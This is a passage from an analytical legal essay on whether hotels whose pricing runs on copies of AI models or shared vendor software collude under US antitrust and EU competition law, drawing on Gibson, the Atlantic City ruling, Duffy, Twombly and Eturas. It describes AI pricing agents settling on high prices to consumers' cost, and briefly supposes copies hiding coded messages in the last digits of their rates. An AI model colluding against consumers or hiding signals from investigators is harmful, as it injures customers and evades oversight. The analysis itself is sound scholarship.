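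The holdings are compatible, because the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had a rim. But the two courts reasoned differently on one point. The Las Vegas guests had complained that the software led hotels to charge more and fill fewer rooms. Bea answered that firms normally try to maximize profit, while the Third Circuit treated much the same change as evidence of collusion. A court that follows Bea on this point would give less weight to evidence that occupancy fell as prices rose.

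The Third Circuit sent the case back to the trial court and noted that the guests will need evidence there for what they have so far only alleged. Goerlich and colleagues expected the hotels to ask the Supreme Court for review, but thought the undeveloped facts might make the Court less likely to grant it. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026), published on September 1, reported no later step in the case. If the software turns out not to combine hotels' data, the main factual difference between the two cases will disappear.

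### Why pooled data matters so much

Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus that a complaint can survive only if it alleges that the vendor pooled rivals' sensitive data to recommend prices. Trial courts still differ. Arnold & Porter list a March 2026 Illinois decision dismissing claims against Amadeus, a travel technology company, among the rulings for defendants.

A firm's willingness to share confidential data with a vendor can help show that it has an agreement with rivals who use the same vendor. In *Duffy*, tenants sued ten owners or operators of apartment buildings and Yardi, the vendor of their rent-setting software. The Western District of Washington adopted an argument from a similar Tennessee case about RealPage, another vendor. On that argument, a landlord gains nothing by letting a vendor use its confidential rents to advise competitors unless it knows that it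 will benefit from their data in return. Contributing the data therefore suggests an understanding with the other landlords.

This inference has limits, because a hotel has to give its pricing software some of its own records to get useful advice, whatever its rivals do. Its consent to the vendor's use of those records for *other* hotels does need explaining, but it may only mean that nobody read the contract carefully or that the vendor offered no alternative. The inference is much stronger if the hotel knew about the pool and could have kept its data out.

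The judge in *Duffy* also applied *Interstate Circuit* directly. Yardi allegedly advertised higher rents than a competitive market would allow, and existing customers publicly praised not having to worry about being underbid. On this reasoning, new customers who signed up were accepting an invitation to join the conspiracy. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) notes that the judge treated the alleged conspiracy as illegal per se, creating an apparent split among trial courts. The Tennessee judge had also found an agreement plausible but applied the rule of reason.

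Pooling can also reduce what a hotel earns by undercutting. In the four-hotel example, a hotel that cuts its price from $205 to $161 earns $35.5 per potential guest that night, because its rivals find out too late to respond. Suppose the vendor's software detects the planned discount and moves the other three to $161 for the same night. By the demand formula, each hotel then earns about $14.5, less than the $20.1 it would have earned at $205. A hotel that cared only about that night's profit would therefore keep its price at $205, whereas without the pooled data it would always undercut.

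Better data doesn't always help rivals coordinate. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that more accurate demand forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers will pay high prices. The effect depends on what the software does with the information, such as whether it warns each hotel of its rivals' discounts or only predicts how busy the town will be.

An allegation of pooling can also turn out to be wrong. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California state case about the same software as *Duffy*, the defendants won on October 6, 2025, without a trial (*Final Judgment*, 2025). The legal blog Inside Class Actions describes it as the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach a decision on the evidence, and reports that the court relied on "critical" material that Yardi had handed over. Yardi (2025) says it won because its software, by design, cannot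 use any client's confidential pricing information to recommend prices.

*Duffy* is still unresolved. Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al* reported in March 2026 that the tenants were opposing Yardi's attempt to win that case, too, without a trial. Later that month, the judge dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because the court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026).

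Together, the Yardi cases suggest that a complaint about variant D would succeed or fail on what it alleged about pooling. They also suggest that the evidence would come from the vendor's code and data records, and from replays without the pooled data.

### The RealPage and Willow Bridge settlements

The Justice Department has reached settlements that restrict the data landlords' pricing software may use. A court can enforce these settlements, called consent decrees, against the companies that sign them, but they don't establish what the law requires of anyone else.

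In the May 2026 speech, Glad described RealPage's November 2025 decree. The company may use only rental data at least 12 months old, and may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state. It must adopt a department-approved antitrust policy and cooperate in the continuing case against landlords. A court-appointed monitor oversees compliance. The decree does not prohibit the software or algorithmic pricing in general.

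In July 2026, the department reached a settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used RealPage's software. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp reports that the settlement bars landlords from exchanging competitively relevant pricing information when they are in a position to communicate about prices. The department alleged that Willow Bridge and other landlords had shared data through the software and had also talked to one another about rents, pricing strategies and the software's settings. It also objected to rules in the software that "aligned pricing". A vendor could create a similar problem without pooling data by instructing each hotel's copy of the model not to undercut the other hotels.

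The product in variant D would break RealPage's terms in two ways. It would use next month's bookings and next week's planned discounts rather than year-old data, and it would base recommendations on four hotels in one town rather than on statewide figures. A hotel vendor that adopted RealPage's restrictions could still train its model on how demand usually responds to school holidays or bad weather, but it could not give a copy tonight's count of empty rooms at the hotel across the street.

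Private lawsuits against RealPage have continued separately. According to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*, the Tennessee judge refused to let state attorneys general join settlement negotiations but agreed to consider their objections to the terms.

### A promise to follow the recommendations

For Hovenkamp, the most important fact is what the firms promised to do with the vendor's advice. If a vendor collects rivals' prices and costs and sends back aggregated information, the arrangement is an agreement to exchange information, which is often legal. If the vendor also asks each subscriber to commit to charging the price it recommends, the arrangement becomes price fixing. This is true even if the subscribers promised one another nothing, because each made the same promise to the vendor.

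This makes a rim easier to prove than under *Gibson*. Hovenkamp says the *Gibson* decision "seems quite wrong", even though Bea quoted the antitrust treatise Hovenkamp co-wrote for the point that an "ordinary sales contract" does not restrain trade. The hotels could let the software set their rates automatically, and they usually accepted its recommendations. Bea thought a hotel might accept them simply because it trusted the advice or found it convenient.

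A high acceptance rate can't settle this disagreement by itself. If the software recommends $133 and a manager accepts, the manager may have intended to charge about that much anyway. Accepting $205 is more revealing, because the hotel gives up the immediate gain from undercutting. It might do so because it fears retaliation or has promised to follow the software. Evidence about overrides helps separate these explanations. If managers often want to charge less but the vendor discourages or penalizes overrides, the vendor is enforcing something that looks like a promise.

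The American Antitrust Institute relied on a similar combination of facts in the Atlantic City case. The hotels knowingly shared sensitive data with the software and almost always accepted its recommendations. This functional approach judges an arrangement by how it works in practice, so a contract that calls the rates "recommendations" would not be decisive. The Third Circuit took the same approach, quoting the Supreme Court's instruction in *American Needle* to consider how the parties "actually operate". Under this approach, a court can infer the commitment Hovenkamp looks for from the parties' behaviour.

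Hovenkamp also insists that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do. In variant D, a manager could participate by signing a contract with a clause about pooled data, or by promising a sales representative to stop overriding the software. If no manager did anything like this, a court following Hovenkamp's reasoning would find little to call an agreement.

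### When the hub is a general-purpose model

The hotels in variant A use a general-purpose model rather than a product designed for their industry. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the defendants in Atlantic City, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit thought the concern was fair but found the comparison too simple. A spreadsheet doesn't collect confidential figures from one station and use them to advise another.

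A general-purpose model can resemble either the spreadsheet or Cendyn's alleged product, depending on what it does with its users' data. In his speech, Glad considered two competitors that give the same pricing model non-public data about prices, capacity or supply, and then follow its recommendations. He argued that the model could become the hub of a conspiracy if each firm understood that its data would shape the advice the other received and relied on. He added that, under their published terms, most AI providers train their models on user inputs by default.

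That statement does not apply to every pricing agent, because consumer accounts and business contracts often have different rules. In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they would not train on customers' inputs by default, but they generally could train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. Because terms change and companies can negotiate their own, a court would need the contract that applied when each hotel used the model. A manager who pasted next month's bookings into a personal chatbot account might have accepted very different terms from those in a hotel's business contract.

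Even if the provider trains on the hotels' inputs, training is usually a poor way to pass on current information. The information can affect rivals only after the provider has trained and released a new version, and by then information about next weekend's discounts is out of date. One hotel's records would also be a tiny part of the training data and might have no detectable effect on a rival's price. A shared database that every copy can search, or a vendor that inserts all four hotels' bookings into each copy's instructions, would pass on the same information immediately.

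The inference from *Duffy* is weaker here too. A hotel that gives its booking data to a general-purpose model gets useful advice in return whether or not its rivals do the same, so sharing the data is in its own interest even without an understanding with them. Public terms that permit training might show that the hotel knew where its data could go, but they would not show that it knew its rivals were supplying theirs or that it expected them to hold their prices.

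Retraining on pricing results, as in Cao and Hu's theory, is a more serious possibility. All four hotels would receive prices from a model that had learned from their combined results, though none would receive another's booking data. Glad said that a firm whose pricing system depends on competitors' confidential inputs should expect the department to ask why that isn't coordination. Such a firm could answer that the model had learned only general lessons about demand. That answer would be much harder to believe if the vendor had told its customers that retraining would teach the model to avoid price wars between them.

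How the hotels use the base model is therefore a better guide to liability than the model itself. The table applies the cases to four arrangements. Its assessments are predictions for hotels that have not otherwise communicated.

| Arrangement | What connects the hotels | Evidence of a rim |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate set-ups on one base model, with no training on inputs | The model's general pricing tendencies | Very weak |
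| Four separate set-ups, with training on inputs | Possible traces of old data in later versions | Weak, unless each hotel expected rivals' data to shape its advice |
| One pricing product that keeps each hotel's data separate | The same instructions and pricing method | Weak from the purchases alone, but stronger if the vendor promised that all users would avoid undercutting |
| One pricing product that pools current data | Each hotel's plans affect its rivals' prices | Strong, if the hotels knew this and usually followed the recommendations |

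A vendor that sells all four hotels the same finished product can coordinate them by choosing the instructions, telling each hotel who else has subscribed, and monitoring whether managers follow the recommendations. The developer of the base model may not know that the four hotels compete. Under *Gibson*, though, independent purchases of the same finished product are only parallel conduct.

### Deciding variant D

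The original description of variant D leaves out what the hotels knew. Suppose the vendor told all four that it would use their current data to set one another's recommended prices, and their managers then accepted nearly every recommendation. These facts closely resemble those in the Atlantic City complaint. A court in the Third Circuit should let the guests' case proceed. One in the Ninth Circuit probably should too, as long as the guests do not rely only on the separate licences but also claim that the hotels agreed with one another.

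If the evidence then confirmed those facts, the better conclusion would be that the hotels had an agreement. Each shared its confidential plans in return for advice shaped by its rivals' plans, and each expected the others to follow that advice. Using a vendor would not excuse them. The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all how to price. Under that test, if Bob can't do it, an algorithm probably can't either. The guests would ask the court to apply the per se rule. The hotels would point to the Tennessee judge's choice of the rule of reason and argue that the software also helped them forecast demand.

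The answer changes if the hotels didn't know about the pool. Each would have thought it was buying advice based on its own records and public rates, and the vendor can't create an agreement among its customers without their participation. Glad and the Third Circuit both treat what the firms understood as central. But a hotel that learned about the pool and then renewed its subscription would be in a weaker position, much like the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* who continued after learning that the others had joined.

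If the hotels knew about the pool but routinely set their own prices, the guests would have a weaker price-fixing case. They could still challenge the exchange of information, normally under the rule of reason. The age and detail of the data and the number of competitors would all matter. Pooling live occupancy figures and planned discounts from the only four hotels in town would be hard to defend, particularly if the vendor could have produced useful forecasts from older data.

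The hotels could also contest damages. The copies in variant A reached $205 without any pooled data, so the hotels could claim that the vendor's pool cost their guests nothing extra. If a replay without the pool also ended at $205, the guests could struggle to prove that the agreement made them overpay.

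## When the copies neither communicate nor share data

In variants A and B, guests who sue have no messages or pooled database to show a court. They have to prove an agreement from the prices, the software or the managers' choice of software. Only the managers in variant B chose the model partly because they knew rivals used it.

### Why American courts tolerate parallel prices

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). A suburban Baltimore cinema claimed that film companies had conspired to reserve new releases for downtown cinemas, but it had no direct evidence of an agreement. The jury sided with the companies, and the Court upheld the verdict. It held that parallel behaviour does not conclusively prove an agreement and is not an offence in itself, although a jury may take it into account. In *Brooke Group*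 (1993), the Court described tacit collusion, in which firms in a concentrated market keep prices high by recognizing their shared interests, as "not in itself unlawful".

*Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007) applied the rule to the start of a lawsuit. Customers accused regional telephone companies of obstructing new competitors and staying out of one another's territories. Souter, writing for the Court, held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, because parallel conduct is just as consistent with firms responding separately to the same market as with a conspiracy. The case ended before the customers could demand internal documents.

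Only the managers' emails are likely to distinguish variant B from variant A, and guests normally get those emails only after a judge has let the case proceed. Unless an insider talks, the legal complaints in the two variants would look the same.

Souter's opinion also gives examples of parallel conduct that would be enough. Both sides in the case accepted one of them, in which several competitors make "complex and historically unprecedented changes in pricing structure" at the same moment for no other discernible reason. This kind of evidence is weaker when the competitors use copies of one model. If the developer updates the model on Tuesday, four hotels might change their weekend premiums and cancellation terms in the same way on Wednesday. That would be startling if four managers had done it, but here the update explains it, just as shared training explains why some of Lee's agents opened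 at identical prices. A commentary that Souter quotes excludes "independent responses to common stimuli", and shared training is a common stimulus. The guests could reply that the hotels chose to expose themselves to it, but then their case depends on the choice of model.

### Turner's objection and Richard Posner's reply

Donald Turner, who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, supplied the main justification for the rule in a 1962 article. *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* (Panner, 2018) summarizes his argument. Turner accepted that the words of Section 1 might cover rivals who take one another into account when setting prices. But he thought a court had no remedy to offer, because each firm was behaving rationally on its own. Ordering a hotel to set its price as if its rivals would never react is much harder than ordering hotels to stop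 meeting.

The four hotels show how awkward such an order would be. Telling a hotel to ignore its rivals' prices would defeat the purpose, since it has to know that they charge $205 to work out that undercutting them at $161 would be most profitable. The order would instead have to forbid looking ahead, so that each hotel charged whatever would earn it the most tonight, given last night's prices. By the demand formula, all four would go from $205 to $161, then to $142, $135 and $134, and reach $133 on the fifth night. But the judge would then be writing the hotels' pricing policy and supervising it indefinitely.

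This objection is weaker for software than for people, because a copy has written instructions that can be checked, whereas nobody can check whether a manager considered future profit. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, telling copies to ignore future profit brought prices down to the competitive level. Fish and colleagues' milder instruction barely changed prices, so an order that worked for one model might fail for another.

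Richard Posner, later a federal appeals judge, answered Turner in 1969. According to Lopatka (1996) in *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, Posner argued that when several firms price above the competitive level, the cause is always collusion, whether explicit or tacit. He relied on work by the economist George Stigler showing that firms in a concentrated market do not automatically reach the monopoly price. If high prices require some cooperation, firms can choose not to cooperate, and the threat of penalties can influence that choice.

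Posner (2002), writing as a judge in *In re High Fructose Corn Syrup Antitrust Litigation*, explained how the theory could fit the statute. A firm that raises its price expecting rivals to follow makes an offer, and the rivals accept it by raising theirs. He compared this to a customer who picks up a newspaper in a shop, intending to pay, and so forms a contract with the shop without either of them speaking. He added that courts still generally require an express agreement, and the plaintiffs in that case had accepted this requirement.

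The theory does not fit every case in which copies reach a high price. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents started high and came down, so no agent made an offer by raising its price. The theory would fit better if all the hotels had been charging $133 and one copy had raised its price to $205 and waited. Alone at that price, its hotel would earn about $1.90 per potential guest instead of $8.15, so the move would make sense only if the others were likely to follow.

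By 2015 Posner had changed his mind, in what Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, calls a "virtual volte-face". In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), customers accused four mobile carriers of fixing the price of individual text messages. Posner wrote that a ban on tacit collusion was not the law "and probably shouldn't be". Under such a ban, a seller in a market that favours a high common price would have no safe price to charge unless courts made it prove that its price only covered its costs, which would turn antitrust into price regulation. A newcomer that charged the going rate would also break the law, which might keep newcomers out.

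Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, answers Turner's objection by pointing to deterrence. A large enough penalty makes it rational to charge a different price, so a court does not have to order anyone to act irrationally. For the four hotels, charging $205 instead of $133 adds about $12 of profit per potential guest, while trebled damages would come to about $41. Competing would be more profitable if the chance of having to pay those damages exceeded roughly 29 percent.

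In *AI and Interdependent Pricing*, Davis and Reddy (2020) respond to Posner's point about the safe price. They argue that a seller can charge noticeably less than its rivals, because customers are unlikely to sue the one firm that cut its price. A hotel that dropped to $190 would even earn more that night, about $27 per potential guest. This works for the first cut, but if its rivals follow, the hotel has to decide how low a price is low enough. That depends on an estimate of the competitive price, and Posner's worry about fair notice still applies to prices within that estimate's margin of error.

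### The plus factors, applied to copies

Beyond parallel prices, courts commonly look for a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or assurances.

Motive is easy to show but proves little. Each hotel earns about two and a half times as much at $205 as at $133, and each told its copy to maximize long-run profit. But every firm in a concentrated market has the same motive, including firms that price independently.

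Conduct against self-interest carries more weight as evidence of an agreement. Fisher argues in *Tacit Agreements to Collude* (2025, in the magazine *Antitrust*) that courts should give it particular weight because Section 1 exists to protect independent decisions. A hotel that keeps its price at $205 passes up the immediate gain from undercutting its rivals. But if they would have retaliated, keeping the price was in the hotel's own interest and can be explained without an agreement.

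Suppose instead that replays show the other copies would not have retaliated against a price cut. A human manager who kept passing up the profit from such a cut would arouse suspicion, because a promise to the other hotels would explain it. The same behavior from a copy is much weaker evidence of a promise, because the copy may hold its price through inertia, as Lee's Claude and Gemini agents mostly did.

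The evidence in the corn syrup case was stronger. The producers sometimes bought syrup from one another when they could have made it more cheaply themselves, which helped each keep its share of the market. They all priced one grade at 90 percent of the other, although the evidence suggested that it cost only 65 percent as much to make. Posner's court sent the case to trial. Comparable evidence here would be a hotel with empty rooms sending guests to a rival to keep the rival's share from falling.

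Kaplow identifies a "paradox of proof" in markets where firms can easily coordinate without talking. The risk to customers is greatest there, yet a defendant can argue that the firms had no need to conspire. Davis and Reddy report that many courts treat high prices in a concentrated market as a sign of conspiracy, while others treat the same facts as an innocent explanation. The paradox is stronger when the firms use copies of one model. An expert who proved that four copies of this model reliably reach $205 by themselves would have shown serious harm, but the same testimony would help the hotels show that nobody needed to agree.

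In variants A and B, the copies hold no meetings and exchange no messages or assurances. Hovenkamp notes in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that courts may treat an exchange of information as a plus factor, but these copies use only public rates and their own hotels' records. Fisher reports a proposal to count some technical features as plus factors too, including digital signatures, cryptography and private channels between algorithms. An investigator should also look for messages hidden in public data. Kaplow suggested in 2011 that firms might send coded messages by delaying a web posting by a chosen number of milliseconds. If the copies encoded messages in the last digits of their rates, the case would belong with variant C.

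Incriminating words in a copy's notes would not prove an agreement. In the text messaging case, the customers built their case around an internal email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price increase "colusive". Posner replied that the word fitted tacit collusion just as well. The executive had also written that the other carriers' increases did not mean "we have to follow", which someone bound by an agreement would be unlikely to write. The same reasoning would apply to a copy that describes the market as collusive but considers each night whether to undercut.

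### Choosing the model because rivals use it

Panner, who represented Verizon in that case, separates imitation from tacit collusion by asking whether a move is profitable only if rivals follow. An airline's fee for checked bags may succeed even if no other airline charges one, so rivals that adopt it later are just copying a good idea. But a price increase on a product identical to those of rivals usually fails unless they raise their prices too.

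Hotels that choose a model because it forecasts demand well are imitating in this sense, even if all four choose the same one. A manager in variant B who values the model partly because its copies tend not to undercut one another is counting on the other hotels to keep using it. That choice is interdependent, but interdependence is lawful under *Brooke Group* and *Twombly*, and it is hard to see why depending on a rival's software should be worse than depending on a rival's price.

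Davis and Reddy consider the argument that each purchase amounts to joining a conspiracy, but conclude that it "just seems to beg the question" when the sellers have not agreed that they will all buy. The Ninth Circuit's view that rivals may independently license the same software also weighs against the argument. So does the order of events, since the first hotel to adopt the model can't have done so because the others already had it, and the fourth is following three decisions it had no part in.

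The case for an agreement would be stronger if somebody had invited the hotels to act together, as the cinema company invited film distributors to do in *Interstate Circuit*. A magazine article about how the model tends to set prices is much weaker evidence, because its author has proposed nothing to the hotels. A hotel manager who said at a trade dinner, "We'll stay with it as long as everyone else does," would come close to making an offer.

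A manager who keeps using the model after prices rise knows more than before but has not thereby agreed to anything with rivals. Adam Cella, a lawyer for a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, predicted at the conference MLex covered that companies' self-interest would ensure they know when "their tools are colluding". Even if he is right and all four managers have noticed, each may lawfully watch three rivals charge $205 and decide to match them. Glad's warning about AI agents, as DLA Piper (2026) reports it, concerns what a firm could not lawfully do directly, so leaving that decision to a copy does not make it unlawful. Renewing the subscription would be stronger evidence of agreement if it answered a proposal.

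One advantage for the guests is that the choice of model is a separate act, with a known date, that a court could reverse. This partly answers Turner's objection that there is nothing to prohibit.

### What one copy can infer about the others

Copies of one model are more alike than human managers are, and a copy might also reason from that likeness. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that a rational player who knows the others are equally rational and in the same position should expect them to reach the same conclusion. The player should therefore pick the action that works best if everyone picks it. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. When he tested it on 20 friends with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, 14 chose to betray rather than cooperate.

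People have good reason to doubt that others think exactly as they do. Copies of one model have less. Suppose a copy at $205 considers charging $161 tonight, and puts a probability *q* on the other three making the same cut at the same moment. If they do, all four charge $161 and its hotel earns $14.5 per potential guest. If none of them does, it earns $35.5. On average the cut earns

14.5 × *q* + 35.5 × (1 − *q*) = 35.5 − 21.0 × *q*

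If the copy can count on the others to hold when it holds, holding earns $20.1. Holding is then the better choice once *q* exceeds 15.4 ÷ 21.0, or about 0.73. This reasoning doesn't depend on retaliation, so it would apply even on the last night before all four hotels closed permanently.

Smaller cuts are harder to deter. The threshold is about 0.90 for a cut to $190 and 0.96 for a cut to $200, because a small cut costs almost nothing if everyone matches it and still wins guests if nobody does. So a copy with *q* at 0.73 would not keep its price at $205. The table, calculated from the demand formula, gives the price at which a copy expects no gain from raising or lowering its price, if the others make the same move with probability *q* and otherwise leave their prices unchanged.

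| Probability that the others make the same move | Price at which no copy expects to gain by moving |
|---|---|
| 0 | $133 |
| 0.5 | $161 |
| 0.73 | $184 |
| 0.9 | $199 |
| 1 | $205 |

At $184, each hotel earns about $18.6 per potential guest, a collusion index of 0.87. The expectation can raise prices substantially even when it is far from certain. It can also push prices up from $133, since a copy that expects the others to mirror an increase has a reason to raise its own price.

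The usual objection is that one copy's choice does not cause the others'. The hotels post their prices simultaneously, so a copy cannot change what the other three charge that night. If they charge $205, it earns $35.5 by charging $161 and $20.1 by staying at $205. If they charge $161, it earns about $16.8 by charging $142 and about $5.3 by charging $205. Even if the others priced themselves out of the market, its best price would be about $180. For a single night, $205 is therefore never the best price, whatever the others charge. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it recommends cutting the price. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the result one should expect given that one has taken it, so it can recommend staying at $205. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

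How the copies actually choose matters more to a court, and there is no good evidence that they price in this way. The prompt in Lee's experiment did not identify the rivals' models, so the agents had no basis for the inference. Identical copies could also choose differently by chance, because Lee ran every model at a setting that makes it pick partly at random from its likely answers. Similarity does not guarantee cooperation either, since Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and still betrayed one another.

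A hotel could supply the missing information by adding a sentence to its copy's instructions saying that the other three hotels use the same model. An investigator who found that sentence should replay the market without it. The sentence would also be evidence about the manager's motives, because it does little to help forecast demand.

### A meeting of minds, or a good prediction

Souter wrote in *Twombly* that parallel conduct needs some further circumstance "pointing toward a meeting of the minds". Copies that hold their prices because each expects the others to do the same might seem to fit that description almost literally. No court appears to have ruled on whether such an expectation is an agreement.

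The case for calling this an agreement is that each copy relies on the others, is right to do so, and could work out that the others rely on it. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had no direct contact either, but each had received a proposal it could have refused. Copies that merely expect the same behaviour from one another have no proposal to accept or refuse.

The copies also have made no commitment to one another that they could break. Souter quotes another commentary on the "sense of obligation that one generally associates with agreement". If a copy cuts its price to $161, it has broken no promise to the others, who only predicted its price wrongly. Similarly, two pupils of the same teacher who write the same answer in separate exam rooms have not cheated, even if each was certain what the other would write. Under present law, the copies are better described as predicting one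 another's prices than as agreeing on them.

A built-in commitment would be harder to classify. Davis and Reddy imagine competitors each choosing an AI system designed to commit in advance to a pricing strategy that other systems will quickly recognize. If a developer advertised that copies of its model never undercut one another, a hotel that bought the model for that reason would be buying a promise about its rivals as well as a prediction. Its purchase would look much more like accepting an invitation, especially if every buyer had seen the same advertisement.

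### Readings of Section 1 that might reach the hotels

Fisher starts from the existing rule that tacit agreements are illegal. He says courts have made them steadily harder to prove because they assumed that cartels are unstable and that firms in concentrated markets seldom need them. He thinks pricing algorithms undermine those assumptions. He also suggests that courts have in practice settled the dispute between Turner and Posner by inferring a tacit agreement only where they can prohibit something specific, such as communication or information sharing. Courts could also prohibit a shared algorithm that helps keep prices high.

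Fisher makes that suggestion about software that acts as a hub for competitors' data. It works less well for a general-purpose model. A court could order some of the hotels to switch to another model, but Lee's mixture of Claude and Gemini charged more than Claude alone, so the order could make guests worse off. Fisher acknowledges that there is no consensus on whether existing law covers algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

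Davis and Reddy rely instead on the word "combination" in Section 1, which forbids a "combination in the form of trust or otherwise" as well as a conspiracy. Following Kaplow, they argue that sellers have combined if their high prices work only because the others also charge them, whether or not they communicated, so judges could prohibit the practice without waiting for Congress. They would begin with AI, partly because it may let many more sellers coordinate and partly because its records might show whether a price came from competition or from reliance on rivals' restraint. They concede that firms could escape a rule limited to AI by keeping a person just involved enough in pricing, which might be a reason to apply the rule to all sellers.

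The statute's wording leaves room for this reading, but the case law does not. Courts do not treat "combination" as a separate requirement, and in *Twombly* the Supreme Court said the "crucial question" is whether conduct came from an independent decision or an agreement. A trial judge would have to depart from that precedent to adopt Davis and Reddy's approach. The records may also be less helpful than Davis and Reddy hoped in 2020. In later experiments, a model's written reasoning was a poor guide to how collusive its pricing was.

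Enforcers disagree as well. Ashley Walters, of the District of Columbia attorney general's office, said in March 2026 that an algorithm serving only one firm can create antitrust risk if it ends up stabilizing prices, according to MLex. Two days later, Matthew Michaloski of the Utah attorney general's office said that fully autonomous tacit collusion would be "a tricky one to do anything with" under existing law, as May (2026) reported in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws' reach, Utah enforcer says*. Walters focuses on the effect on prices, but under *Twombly* that effect cannot replace an agreement. Glad has said that algorithmic cases carry the same burdens of proof as any other cartel case.

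Eric Posner also doubts that traditional antitrust law could deal with independent algorithms that reach collusive prices. Asked about this at the conference, he said, "I think you would have to change a great deal." Like Turner, he reasoned that it is very hard to tell a firm to choose a price without paying attention to the information around it, especially when rivals' prices are on the web. A court could respond that it would restrict only how a copy uses those prices, for instance by ordering the hotel to ignore future profit. But it would first have to find a violation, and there is none in variant A.

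A federal judge would therefore probably dismiss the guests' complaint in variant A. In variant B, the guests would need an insider's help to get further, such as a former manager who gives them an email that reads, "The other three have it, and it doesn't start price wars with itself." A judge who followed the text messaging opinion would probably read this as a description of tacit collusion. The guests would cite the Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling, but the hotels in that case allegedly knew that their rivals would not lower rates because the vendor used everyone's confidential data. The manager in variant B only believes that the product behaves a certain way, and the guests would probably lose unless they could also show an invitation or an assurance from the vendor or another hotel.

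## How European law would treat the same cases

American guests would probably lose in variants A and B because they couldn't prove an agreement. A European competition authority doesn't always need to prove one, because Article 101 of the EU treaty also prohibits *concerted practices*, or knowing cooperation short of an agreement. Linsey McCallum, the acting head of the European Commission's competition department, said at a conference in March 2026 that a concerted practice or an exchange of sensitive information is enough without an agreement, and that a large review of pricing algorithms had already produced "some red flags" (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*).

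The Commission and national authorities enforce Article 101, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final word on its meaning.

### Contact between rivals

The Court set out the basic rule in *Suiker Unie v Commission* (1975), a case about sugar producers accused of protecting one another's home markets. It held that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without the worked-out plan that the producers argued was required. Each firm must decide for itself how to behave on the market. It may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or will probably do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them whose purpose or effect is to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans.

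The petrol station owner who reads the sign across the road is therefore safe under European law too. The European Commission uses the same example in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Posted prices help drivers compare stations, even though rivals can also read them.

Parallel prices alone are weak evidence of contact. In *Wood Pulp II* (1993), wood pulp producers had announced nearly identical prices at nearly the same time, quarter after quarter. The Commission treated this as proof of a concerted practice. The Court appointed its own experts, who found that the market could explain the pattern. Paper makers wanted early notice of prices and told each seller what the others were charging, so news of an increase spread fast. The Court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation, and it annulled most of the decision.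 This rule is at least as demanding as the American one. For four copies of one model, shared training would be another plausible explanation.

The position changes once an authority can show contact. A concerted practice requires concertation between firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. In *Commission v Anic* (1999), which concerned a plastics cartel, the Court held that an authority doesn't have to prove the causal link separately. If rivals have been in contact and stay active on the market, the Court presumes that they used what they learned unless they prove otherwise. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that a single meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply. The case concerned Dutch mobile operators that had met once to discuss what they paid dealers for signing up subscribers.

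### The travel agencies that received a message

The closest precedent for the four hotels is *Eturas* (2016), whose text appears in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. Lithuanian travel agencies sold package tours on their own websites through a shared booking system called E-TURAS. Eturas, the company that ran the system, had no power under the agencies' licences to change their prices. On 25 August 2009, its director sent at least one agency an email entitled "Vote", asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent.

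Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator wrote to at least two agencies through its internal mail, announcing that, in view of the agencies' wishes, the system would cap online discounts at 3 percent from 2 pm. The administrator wrote that the cap would protect the agencies' commission and "normalise the conditions of competition". Eturas then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

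A cap like this would remove most of the reward for undercutting in the four-hotel market. If a hotel could take no more than 3 percent off $205, its lowest price would be about $199. By the demand formula, if it charged that while the others stayed at $205, it would earn about $23 per potential guest, $2.9 more than if it held its price. Without a cap, the best cut would earn it $15.4 more than holding.

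One agency reported the arrangement and received immunity. In 2012, the Lithuanian Competition Council found that 30 agencies and Eturas had infringed Article 101 and imposed fines totalling 5 million litas, about €1.4 million. The agencies argued that Eturas had acted alone. Some said they had never read the message because very little of their revenue came through the system. The Council replied that the system had made meetings unnecessary and that a business can't ignore messages about the tools it works with.

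Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies knew of the cap and approved of it. The answer depends on the evidence about each agency.

| Evidence about an agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Eturas sent it the message, and nothing else suggests that it knew | The court may not presume that it knew |
| Other objective and consistent evidence suggests that it knew | The court may presume that it knew, but the agency can show that it never received the message, or did not open it until later |
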